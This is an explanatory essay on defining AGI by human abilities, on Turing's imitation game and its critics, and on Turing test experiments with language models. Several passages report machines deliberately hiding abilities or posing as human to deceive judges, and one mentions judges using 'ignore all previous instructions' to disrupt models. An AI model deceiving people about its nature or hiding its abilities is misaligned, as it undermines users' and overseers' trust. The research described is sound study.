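# Defining artificial general intelligence and strong AI by human abilities

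## What a definition of machine intelligence has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with broad cognitive ability, usually enough to match a human's. For most of the history of computing, each AI program did one job, such as playing chess or filtering spam, and researchers wanted a name for a machine that could do almost any mental task a person can. The name dates from 1997, but the goal goes back at least to the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field. Researchers have never agreed on exactly what a machine must do, or be, to qualify.

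The older phrase "strong AI" has two meanings. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle used it for the claim, which he argued against, that a suitably programmed computer has a mind. In later popular use, it is another name for AGI.

### Breadth and level

Generality is the breadth of tasks a system can handle, which is separate from how well it handles any one of them. A pocket calculator multiplies eight-digit numbers faster and more reliably than any person, but it can do nothing outside arithmetic. Stockfish, a free chess program, beats every grandmaster, but it cannot cook dinner, dispute a phone bill or help a child with fractions. The calculator and Stockfish are usually called narrow. A grandmaster who can do all these things is called general, even if he or she does some of them badly.

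A system can perform well without being general, and the reverse is also true. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, puts calculators at one extreme, as superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) at the other, as general but barely articulate. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) turned the distinction into a grid in *Position*, with level of performance down the side and breadth across the top. The examples show where they placed systems in September 2023.

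| Level | Performance on the tasks in question | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and its rivals of 2023 |
| 2, Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Voice assistants such as Siri | None yet |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammar checkers, image generators | None yet |
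| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None yet |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | Stockfish, AlphaFold (protein structures) | None yet |

The calculator does not appear because Morris and colleagues put it at level zero, "No AI", however well it multiplies.

A definition that separates breadth from level has to say how much of each AGI requires. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that breadth was what mattered and that the language models of the day already had it. Morris and colleagues disagreed because they consider a model general but not yet good enough for AGI if it can write code or do mathematics only unreliably. Many people, however, now use "AGI" to mean a machine far above human level, as Agüera y Arcas complains in Musser's article. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term, calls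 the human level "an arbitrary point".

Breadth has no natural threshold either. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades AI agents by levels of generality rather than sorting them into two categories. Morris and colleagues decline to specify what share of tasks a machine must master. They expect it to be very high but below 100 per cent, because individual people count as generally intelligent despite their uneven abilities.

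### Three kinds of criterion

People who agree on how broad and how good a machine's abilities must be can still disagree about what kind of fact makes it qualify as intelligent, and three kinds of answer recur.

A competence-based definition counts only what a system can do. Morris and colleagues use one, as does *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind. The reasons are largely practical. Measuring what a machine does is far easier than finding out whether it thinks, and its effects on the world depend on what it does. Evaluators also don't have to take a position on how engineers should build it.

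An implementation criterion is a requirement about how the system works inside, for example that its organisation resemble a human brain's. The military analyst Mark Gubrud included one in 1997, in the first recorded use of the term AGI, when he described machines that would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". In *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) set a much more demanding one. They object that definitions by performance give researchers no roadmap and don't say what kind of thing genuine intelligence is. They propose five architectural pillars, including "embodied sensory fusion" and a layer that coordinates the rest, plus a sixth quality, interconnectedness, for which they admit they have no independent measure. Morris and colleagues reply to brain-based definitions that the transformer, the network design behind today's language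 models, succeeded without learning the way people do. That is a good reply if the question is what a machine needs in order to perform, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks intelligence should be defined by something other than performance.

"Human-like" can also describe behaviour. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) distinguishes human-level systems, which match people's accuracy, from human-like ones, which also share people's patterns of error, their uncertainty and the spread of their answers across a population. Making a calculator reproduce human arithmetic errors would make it more human-like but less useful.

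A self-awareness requirement could mean three things. The system might have to hold accurate information about what it is, monitor its own thinking and notice when it is unsure, or be conscious, meaning that it has experiences. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin's 2007 book on AGI required "a reasonable degree of self-understanding", which could cover the first two without the third. Burnell and colleagues include self-monitoring, which they call metacognition, among the ten mental faculties they want to test. Morris and colleagues leave out consciousness because scientists have no agreed method for detecting it in a machine.

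### The blanks in "as good as a human"

Competence-based definitions usually compare machines with people. A standard such as "as good as a human" is incomplete unless it specifies which humans, on which tasks, and with what tools, time and training.

The reference group is the people with whom an evaluator compares the machine. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would compare a machine's English prose with that of fluent, literate English speakers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine-learning researchers, used the median person paid to do the task in 2019. The choice of reference group can reverse the verdict on a machine. A clumsy program for translating Finnish would rank near the top of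 a representative sample of American adults, hardly any of whom read Finnish, but near the bottom of a group of working Finnish translators. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) treats this variability as a reason to deny that "human-level" defines anything.

Definitions differ just as much over which tasks a machine must be able to do. *Forecasting AI Progress* requires more than 90 per cent of the tasks in O\*NET, a large database of what people do in their jobs. Morris and colleagues require most cognitive tasks and no physical ones. A shorter list makes AGI easier to reach even if machines do not improve. *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, in Science News, reports that the field's list has shrunk over the years, from anything a person can do, including car repair, to anything a person can do at a computer, and then to the part of that work with economic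 value.

A definition of machine intelligence has to settle which tools a system may use when it is tested. Burnell and colleagues point out that a test of historical knowledge measures searching instead of memory if the system can search the internet. They compare crediting a model with its tools' abilities to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. At a minimum, they would give the people and the machine the same tools, instructions and worked examples. Morris and colleagues think the choice of tools may depend on the purpose of the comparison. To find out whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that driver is the realistic alternative.

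A definition based on human abilities also has to specify how much training and time the people have. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the research nonprofit METR timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity on the tasks it gave to AI systems. They had about five years' relevant experience on average and made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in all. On the two harder collections of tasks, they succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. So even when the reference group is specified, "can do what a skilled professional can do" leaves open whether the machine must succeed every time or about half the time.

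Most published comparisons give much less. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, all drawn from one toolkit for evaluating models that handle images and text. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and just one of those stated a time limit. Readers told that a model "beat humans" on such a test usually cannot tell whether the humans had ten seconds or an hour. Some evaluators are trying to fix this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI systems' chemical and biological abilities, calls for reports to include the number of human participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, how long they had and what resources they could use.

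### One machine under three criteria

A hypothetical system writes excellent legal briefs but loses overnight everything it learned during the day. When a user asks whether it has an inner life, it answers that it has none.

Under a competence-based definition, the system's briefs alone make it a narrow success, as Stockfish is in chess. To count as AGI it would also need breadth, and its forgetting counts against it. Burnell and colleagues include both learning and memory in their list of faculties, think an AI system should retain what it learns, and regard a score below the human median on even one faculty as a significant weakness. A lawyer whose case runs for eighteen months cannot start afresh every morning. But suppose the developer builds in a notebook, similar to the files lawyers keep, which the system fills each evening and reads each morning. Burnell and colleagues would test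 the whole system, including its built-in tools, so the notebook would count and the weakness might largely disappear.

Under an implementation criterion, good briefs are at most a hint that the machine qualifies, and someone has to examine how it works. If it handles only text, it would presumably fail Subasioglu and Subasioglu's requirement of embodied senses, however good its briefs were. The forgetting would count against it if its design has no counterpart to human long-term memory, but would matter little if the operator wipes its storage at midnight.

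A requirement that a machine be self-aware could mean that it represents itself, monitors its own thinking, or is conscious. A system that can correctly tell a user "I will not remember this tomorrow" represents itself, at least in a thin sense. If the citations it flags as uncertain turn out to be the unreliable ones, it also monitors its own thinking. If it denies having an inner life, that is very little evidence about whether it is conscious, because a developer could train the same system to deny having experiences or to claim them. Three evaluators could agree on every observation of this system and still disagree about whether it meets the requirement, because each could have a different meaning in mind.

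### What people use the definitions for

The definition of AGI matters partly because AGI is a research goal. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and Morris and colleagues describe human-level intelligence as an explicit or implicit aim for much of the field, though *Stop treating \`AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) opposes giving it that role. A somewhat vague goal can still guide research, but the work it leads to depends on the criterion chosen. A laboratory that wants brain-like organisation will build different machines from one that wants to automate office jobs.

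A contract that depends on AGI needs a definition precise enough to verify. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces a clause, in force for years, under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. OpenAI publicly defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which a court could not easily check. According to documents that The Information reported on in December 2024, the companies had privately agreed on a different threshold, which was that the systems could generate the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025, Microsoft announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI, and that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue until the panel did so (Microsoft, 2025). The companies dropped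 this arrangement in an amended deal published in April 2026, under which the payments run through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026).

Forecasts depend heavily on wording. Katja Grace and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), asked researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when full automation of labour would be feasible. The median answers to these similar-sounding questions were 2047 and 2116, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters who share a definition still disagree a good deal, so better wording would remove only part of the spread.

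The Forecasting Research Institute specified most of what a definition has to settle for a survey it ran in April and May 2026, described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming such a system arrives before 2100, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records.

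Public claims about AGI don't have to be specific. When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in September 2026 that AGI was here, neither named a definition, a test or a threshold (AGI Society, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, 2026), so anyone who wanted to check the claim had to pick a definition first. Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" at the launch briefing, which Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took as a sign that the term had become marketing.

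## Turing's imitation game and the arguments about it

In 1950, six years before the Dartmouth conference, the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the oldest test for comparing a machine with people. People still cite it in disputes about AGI. According to *Turing cycles*, four academics recently argued in Nature that Turing would have accepted today's AI systems as intelligent.

### The game and the forecast

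Turing (1950) opens *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" Answering it would require defining "machine" and "think". If those definitions had to follow ordinary usage, he says, the answer would have to come from an opinion poll, which he calls absurd. So he replaces the question with one about a party game.

In Turing's imitation game, a man and a woman sit in one room and an interrogator in another. The interrogator knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is which by asking questions. The players type their answers so that their voices don't give them away. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and might claim that his longest strands of hair are about nine inches. The woman tries to help, probably by telling the truth, but insisting that she is the woman is no use because the man can type the same thing. Then a machine takes the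 man's place. Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as when the players were a man and a woman, and this question replaces "Can machines think?"

The philosopher Jack Copeland, in his introduction to a 2004 reprint of Turing's paper, points out that the party game sets the pass mark. If men fool the interrogator in four games out of ten, the machine has to do about as well. Turing is less clear about whom the machine should imitate, because the other player is a woman when he introduces the game and a man a few pages later. *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, by the AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford, takes the first version literally, so that the machine has to pass as a woman. Copeland thinks Turing probably didn't mean this, since he said in 1952 that the machine should pretend to be a man. Most people now use "Turing test" to mean a simpler game, in which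 a judge tries to tell a machine from a human.

Typing also separates a player's mind from its body. Turing saw no point in giving a thinking machine artificial skin, and he did not want to penalise it for losing beauty contests, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The interrogator can still ask about almost any subject. In Turing's sample exchange, the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, poses a chess problem, and asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The witness declines to write the sonnet, saying it could never write poetry. It takes about thirty seconds to answer the sum and gives 105,621, which is 100 too low. Elsewhere in the paper, Turing says that a machine playing the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would expose it.

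Because the interrogator can change the subject, the game tests breadth. Descartes connected reason with breadth long before computers existed. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, he called reason "a universal instrument" and thought that a machine would need a separate arrangement of parts for every kind of action, far too many to build. Turing answered that one digital computer, with enough memory and the right program, can imitate any other machine of its general type.

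Turing believed that in about fifty years, or by about 2000, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (roughly 125 megabytes) would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions. Guessing would give 50 per cent. He thought that writing such a program by hand would take about sixty people the whole fifty years, and suggested building a simpler machine and teaching it as one teaches a child.

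The 70 per cent figure describes how far Turing thought machines would have come by a certain date, though it is easily mistaken for the pass mark. Hayes and Ford misstate it in another way, saying that the conversations last ten minutes and the machine has to succeed 70 per cent of the time. Turing was much less optimistic about a harder version of the game. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, he said on BBC radio in January 1952 that it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred.

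### A definition, a sufficient condition or a provocation

Turing saw that a thinking machine might fail his test. He wrote that a man who tried to pass as a machine would do very badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once. The man can think all the same, and a machine might likewise do something that deserves to be called thinking but "is very different from what a man does", which the interrogator would notice. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" and replied only that if a machine can play the game well, "we need not be troubled by this objection".

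Copeland finds no evidence in Turing's text that he meant the test as a definition of intelligence. A definition has to cover everything that is intelligent, and Turing had just admitted that his test might not. He called the game a "criterion for 'thinking'", and in the 1952 broadcast he said, "I don't want to give a definition of thinking." The philosopher Ned Block, however, described the test as an influential "behaviorist definition of intelligence", meaning one based on competence.

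On Copeland's reading, passing the test is at most a sufficient condition for thinking, so something that thinks may still fail. He compares passing to breathing unaided, which shows that a person is alive, although a patient on a ventilator is alive too.

Other readers doubt that Turing meant the game as a serious test. His friend Robin Gandy, whom Copeland quotes, remembered him reading parts of the paper aloud "always with a smile, sometimes with a giggle", and thought he had written it as propaganda to make philosophers and scientists take intelligent machines seriously. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) describes the game as a way to separate the idea of thinking from the human species. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) points out that Turing kept changing whether the second player was a woman, a man or another machine, instead of specifying a controlled experiment.

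The game's loose rules give some support to the view that Turing meant it as propaganda rather than as a test, but some of the evidence for that view is poor. *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* maintains that Turing was always careful to call it a game and that commentators turned it into a test, but Turing writes of "our test" more than once when he answers his critics. He also says that the only really satisfactory support for his forecast would come from waiting until the end of the century and "doing the experiment described". Even if he was writing propaganda, he wanted his readers to accept that a machine good enough at the game would deserve to be described as "thinking".

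He argued for that partly on grounds of fairness. People decide that others think by talking to them, without examining their brains. According to IEEE Spectrum, the main message of the 1952 broadcast was that computers should be held to no higher standard than people. Turing used a similar argument against critics who said that a machine without feelings could not think. SelfAwarePatterns' *Why I still think Turing's insight matters* (2025), a blog post answering an article about how language models had killed the test, still defends his idea, but for another reason. It argues that he was right to replace a hopelessly vague question with one whose answer people could check.

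### Passing without intelligence

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argued that Turing's test could fail intelligent machines and pass unintelligent ones. He first blamed the judges, who might reject an intelligent machine because its style of thought seemed mechanical, or accept a stupid one. His example of the latter was ELIZA, a 1960s program that picked out words such as "father" and replied with stock questions like those a psychiatrist might ask. ELIZA needs only about two hundred lines of code, yet the secretary of its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block thought it silly to make the nature of intelligence depend on how gullible people are.

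In his improved version of Turing's test, Block removed the judge and defined intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks. He then described a machine that has this capacity but, he argued, is not intelligent.

The number of conversations that people could type in an hour is enormous but finite. Block imagines a large and clever team that lists every one in which at least one party's replies make sense throughout. To keep the replies consistent, the team writes them all for one character, such as Block's Aunt Bertha answering her nephew's silly questions. The machine stores the list. When someone types a sentence, it finds all the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints the second line. When the person types again, it keeps only the conversations that match all three sentences so far, picks one and prints the fourth line. It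 can continue this way for an hour, or longer with a longer list.

Block says this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, someone on the team thought of that pun. He compares it to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, seeming brilliant without understanding chess. But if engineers gave a machine the means to learn and solve problems, he says, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence doesn't belong to its parents.

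Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. This is a very weak implementation criterion, because it rules out one way of working without requiring any other. He says it would be chauvinism to deny that Martians were intelligent merely because their minds worked differently from ours.

The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine, and Block himself calculates why. English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. If only 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and an hour's conversation might contain a hundred of these, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

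Copeland thinks this disposes of the objection, which Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had already raised in 1956. In his view, the lookup machine shows that something could pass without thinking in an imaginary world with vast, fast memories, but Turing needed to claim only that whatever passes in the real world thinks. Turing also knew about the problem of time. When the mathematician Max Newman remarked in the 1952 broadcast that a machine might take "thousands of millions of years" to work through every variation in chess, Turing replied that the time factor would be the real technical difficulty.

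Block answers that impossible machines are fair counterexamples to a claim about what intelligence is. He is right about that, and anyone who defines intelligence as the ability to converse sensibly has to either accept that the lookup machine is intelligent or change the definition. But Copeland is right about the test, because an examiner testing a real machine can be sure that it isn't using Block's list.

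Block tries to make the machine more practical. It could use Basic English, which has 850 words, and keep its conversations in a branching tree that stores shared openings only once. It would have to do only as well as a real person, who gets bored and misreads things, and it could fall back on ELIZA's tricks when the tree ran out. These savings aren't enough against a determined judge, and Block admits that they only postpone the combinatorial explosion. Even if the judge had only ten possible remarks at each of fifty turns, a complete tree would have 10⁵⁰ branches, about as many as there are atoms in the Earth.

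The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested adding the point about size to the definition, so that a machine counts as intelligent only if it replies sensibly without a search that grows exponentially. Block replied that this concedes his point, because it makes intelligence depend on what happens inside the machine. That seems correct, and it also affects Copeland's defence. Someone who trusts a pass because no lookup table could be large enough is relying on a belief about the machine's insides as well as on its answers. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes Block's conclusion on other grounds, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

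In real tests, a gullible judge is a bigger worry than the lookup machine. A program that relies on tricks might fool an unsuspecting judge for five minutes but not an expert for a day. Hayes and Ford point out that Turing says almost nothing about who the judge should be. They compare the game to an experiment designed to detect nothing, a mistake psychology students learn to avoid. If the judge finds no difference between the players, either there is none worth finding or the judge asked the wrong questions, and the result alone doesn't show which.

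### Failing with intelligence

The psychologist Robert French agreed with Turing, against Block, that any machine that passed the test would be intelligent. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), he objects that only something that had lived a human life could pass.

French makes his point about the Turing test with a story about a Nordic island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there try to define flight. They reject moving through the air as a definition because a thrown pebble does that, staying up because clouds do, and having wings and feathers because penguins do. They settle on a Seagull Test, in which they will certify that a machine flies if they can never tell it from a real seagull on their radar screens. Bullets and soap bubbles rightly fail, but so do helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds. The philosophers protest that they never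 said a machine that failed couldn't fly, and Turing said much the same about his test and thinking. French replies that they have a test for flying like a Nordic seagull.

To show that Turing's test is just as narrow, French imagines a judge who surveys a group of ordinary people before the test. They rate, from 0 to 10, how plausible "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear or the surname of a glamorous film star. Most people would find "Flugblogs" an awful name for a cereal and "Flugly" a rather sweet one for a teddy bear, because "Flugly" brings to mind "snugly" and "cuddly" as well as "ugly". The judge then asks the two players the same questions. The player whose ratings are closer to the group's average is almost certainly the human.

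French calls such questions subcognitive because the answers depend on associations below the level of conscious thought. Another example uses a finding from laboratory psychology. People recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread", so a judge could compare the players' reaction times.

French thinks a ban on such questions as unfair would be impossible to enforce, because everyday words raise the same problem. He would ask the players to rate dry leaves as hiding places, pens as weapons or grand pianos as wheelbarrows. People who grew up around piles of leaves know that children hide in them, though no dictionary mentions it. Any question that probes how someone forms categories or sees analogies will draw on this kind of experience. Such questions can even reveal the shape of a player's body. A person with eyes on their knees would have odd associations with crawling,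 long trousers and crowded corridors, and a persistent judge would notice, although nobody thinks intelligence depends on where one's eyes are.

Ten years later, French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, still held that no computer could pass a rigorous test unless it had experienced the world as humans do. The computer scientist Peter Turney (2001) tested this claim in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, using a simple program to answer a sample of French's questions. The program used statistics from a search engine covering about 350 million web pages. It had no experience of things like leaves and teddy bears, but people had written enough about them for it to give suitable answers.

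Turney's result undermines French's prediction about what machines could never do, but not his complaint about what the questions measure. A program that has learned from human writing can do well on the rating games, while an equally capable Martian that has never read any would do badly only because it knows less about people.

A defender of Turing can fairly say that none of this is a fault in a sufficient condition, since Turing never promised that every thinking thing would pass. But this means we can learn little about most minds from the test. Dogs are more intelligent than spiders, as French observes, and neither will ever pass. A pass-or-fail test can't be used to rank them, or to measure whether this year's machine is better than last year's. The problem is worse if people forget that the condition is only sufficient and treat passing as the goal of AI.

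### Imitation as a goal

Hayes and Ford argued that by 1995 passing the Turing test had become the goal of AI. They cited a recent textbook that defined AI as building a system that could reliably pass the test. They thought this goal was harming the field, partly because of the kind of machine it required. To win, a machine would have to hide any superhuman talents, monitor the impression it was making and persuade the judge that the person in the other room was the machine. Researchers who tried to build one would be making "an artificial con artist".

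Hayes and Ford also thought the goal made researchers disown their successes. The expert systems of the time, programs that gave advice in one field, worked well and made money, yet people dismissed them as brittle because they were useless outside that field. Nobody complains that a camera can only take photographs. Hayes and Ford said there was already no shortage of humans, and they looked forward to owning several "idiot savants", machines that would each do one job, such as mowing the lawn or preparing their taxes.

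Hayes and Ford mainly compare artificial intelligence with artificial flight. For centuries, people who wanted to fly copied birds by building flapping wings, and around 1900 an inventor patented a flying suit covered with feathers. Hayes and Ford don't mock these attempts, because birds were the only known flyers and nobody knew which of their features mattered. But they say progress came when engineers stopped copying. The Wright brothers took problems such as lift, power-to-weight ratio and control separately and solved each by whatever means worked, including box kites and launch catapults. An aeroplane can fly at three times the speed of sound but can't land on a branch. No aircraft would pass a Turing test for flight, which would require it to be indistinguishable from a bird.

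Hayes and Ford were probably right that passing for human is a poor reason to build machines, since hardly anyone who uses a chatbot to draft a letter needs to mistake it for a person. Some of their other judgements look worse now. They wrote that a truly human-like program would be "nearly useless" and that human conversation might always be beyond computers. Chatbots can hold a conversation on almost any subject, and they are useful in large part because people can ask for things in ordinary words. Copying what humans do turned out to be a productive way to build machines.

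The comparison with flight is also weak because anyone could see that the Wright brothers' machine was in the air, whereas intelligence has no equally plain sign, which is why Turing relied on people. Hayes and Ford expected the science of cognition to do for AI what aerodynamics had done for flight, but they left open what would count as cognitive and expected the answer to change as the science developed. French thought that philosophers of AI might need a theory of intelligence more than a test for it, and that the theory would have to cover abilities such as forming categories, learning new concepts and adapting old ones to new surroundings.

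## What happened when machines took the Turing test

For half a century, the programs that fooled people in Turing tests mostly did so by giving them a reason to excuse bad answers. Language models could fool people without doing this, and in 2025 two of them passed a version of the test close to the one Turing described.

### Contests before language models

ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program that imitated a psychiatrist, appeared in 1966. Six years later, Kenneth Colby and his colleagues tested PARRY, a program that answered like a patient with paranoia. They gave psychiatrists transcripts of conversations with PARRY and with real patients, and the psychiatrists did no better than chance at picking out the program. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) explains that people with paranoia also ignore questions and change the subject, so PARRY's failures looked like symptoms.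 Weizenbaum mocked the result by describing a simulation of a patient who never responds, which would run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

Hugh Loebner, a New York maker of theatre equipment, funded an annual prize for the most human-like program. Shieber was a referee at the first contest in 1991. The organisers knew that no program could pass Turing's test, so they limited each conversation to one topic and forbade the judges to use "trickery or guile". Ten judges, recruited through a newspaper advertisement, spent about seven minutes with each of six programs and two people. They ranked all eight from least to most human and drew a line between those they thought were programs and those they thought were people.

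On average, the judges ranked the two people highest. But five of the ten judged Joseph Weintraub's program to be human, and three judged Cynthia Clay, who was discussing Shakespeare, to be a machine. At least one judge thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare. Weintraub had chosen "whimsical conversation" as his topic, so when his program's replies didn't make sense, it seemed to be joking. When Shieber asked him afterwards how he would have exposed the program, Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether it repeated it later, which the rules didn't allow.

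The organisers later dropped the limit on topics, but it still helped a program to pose as a convenient character. *Human-Computer Conversation* reports that the 1998 winner claimed to be a 14-year-old girl marooned on a desert island. The last contest took place in 2019.

Eugene Goostman, a program that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, became famous in June 2014 at an event that the University of Reading ran at the Royal Society in London. Thirty judges typed to a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, and Goostman convinced ten of them that it was human. The university announced, in *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time. Its pass mark of 30 per cent came from Turing's forecast, but a machine that judges couldn't tell from a person would fool about half of them. Goostman's creator,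 Vladimir Veselov, explained that the boy could claim to know anything, but his age made it "perfectly reasonable that he doesn't know everything".

### Language models against one judge

Early tests of language models usually left out the human rival. The judge talked to one partner and had to say whether it was a person. In *Human or Not*, an online game from 2023, more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats of this kind. When the partner was a bot, they guessed correctly in only 60 per cent of games, according to *Who are you?* (2026).

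*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) reports a more controlled version with five-minute chats. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a person 54 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for ELIZA. They recognised real people as human 67 per cent of the time, so GPT-4 was still less convincing than a person. A test in which the judge talks to only one partner is also easy to misread, because a judge who assumes that everyone is human will pass any machine.

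### The three-party experiments

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, restored the human rival to the test. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reported two experiments in which each judge talked to a person and a machine at once and then had to say which was the person. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), added a longer experiment.

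The participants in the first two experiments were 126 psychology students at the university and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge had five minutes to hold two conversations side by side in what looked like a messaging app, and could ask anything in messages of up to 300 characters. The machines waited before replying, longer for longer messages, so that their speed didn't give them away. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 rounds, with a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

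Jones and Bergen tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and its older GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, which they included to check that judges could spot a weak opponent. Each language model received written instructions, known as a prompt. The basic prompt told the model that it was about to take a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human, and gave it the rules and some recent news. A longer prompt also gave it the persona of a young, rather introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models.

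The table gives the percentage of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human. Guessing would give 50.

| Machine | Students | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

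With the persona, both models met the standard Jones and Bergen had set in advance, that judges should do no better than chance. GPT-4.5 far exceeded it, with judges picking it as the human over a real person nearly three times in four. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. The students were harder to fool, perhaps because they could ask each other about the latest slang or where to eat on campus, but most still chose GPT-4.5 with its persona over a fellow student.

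The judges rarely asked the sort of question Turing had imagined. In 61 per cent of games they made small talk about the witness's day or job, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They most often explained their verdicts by pointing to writing style, such as a typo, or to how the conversation flowed, though some cited just a feeling. The earlier argument that an open conversation tests breadth holds only if judges use their freedom to change the subject, and most of these judges hardly did.

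Questions about human experiences such as love were among the least useful, probably because the models had learned from a great deal of writing about them. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a known trick for disrupting language models, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. They also tended to be right when they decided a witness was human because it didn't know something. Turing expected a machine to make arithmetic mistakes on purpose to pass as human, and machines now have to hide their general knowledge as well.

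### Longer and stricter tests

Some critics thought that judges would identify the machines if they had more than five minutes. Two months before Jones and Bergen reported their result, Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) had published a three-party test with no time limit in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*. Their judges identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games. The researchers also ran Turing's party game with a man and a woman, which almost nobody else has done, and the judges identified the man in 16 of 37 games. That is close enough to chance to support using 50 per cent as the pass mark.

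Temtsin and colleagues attribute other researchers' results to the five-minute limit. Their own games against the machine lasted about 14 minutes on average, but they found no significant relation between a game's length and whether the judge was right. Their prompt is a more likely explanation for the difference in results. It told the model to be a student and make small mistakes, but also to answer in formal language, whereas Jones and Bergen's persona used slang. Temtsin and colleagues also used an older model.

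Jones and Bergen then tested the effect of the time limit. They recruited 205 more people from Prolific and made every game last 15 minutes, which nearly tripled the number of messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59 per cent of games, LLaMa-3.1 in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent. Even with triple the time, judges couldn't reliably tell the two language models from people, though they might in a test lasting several hours.

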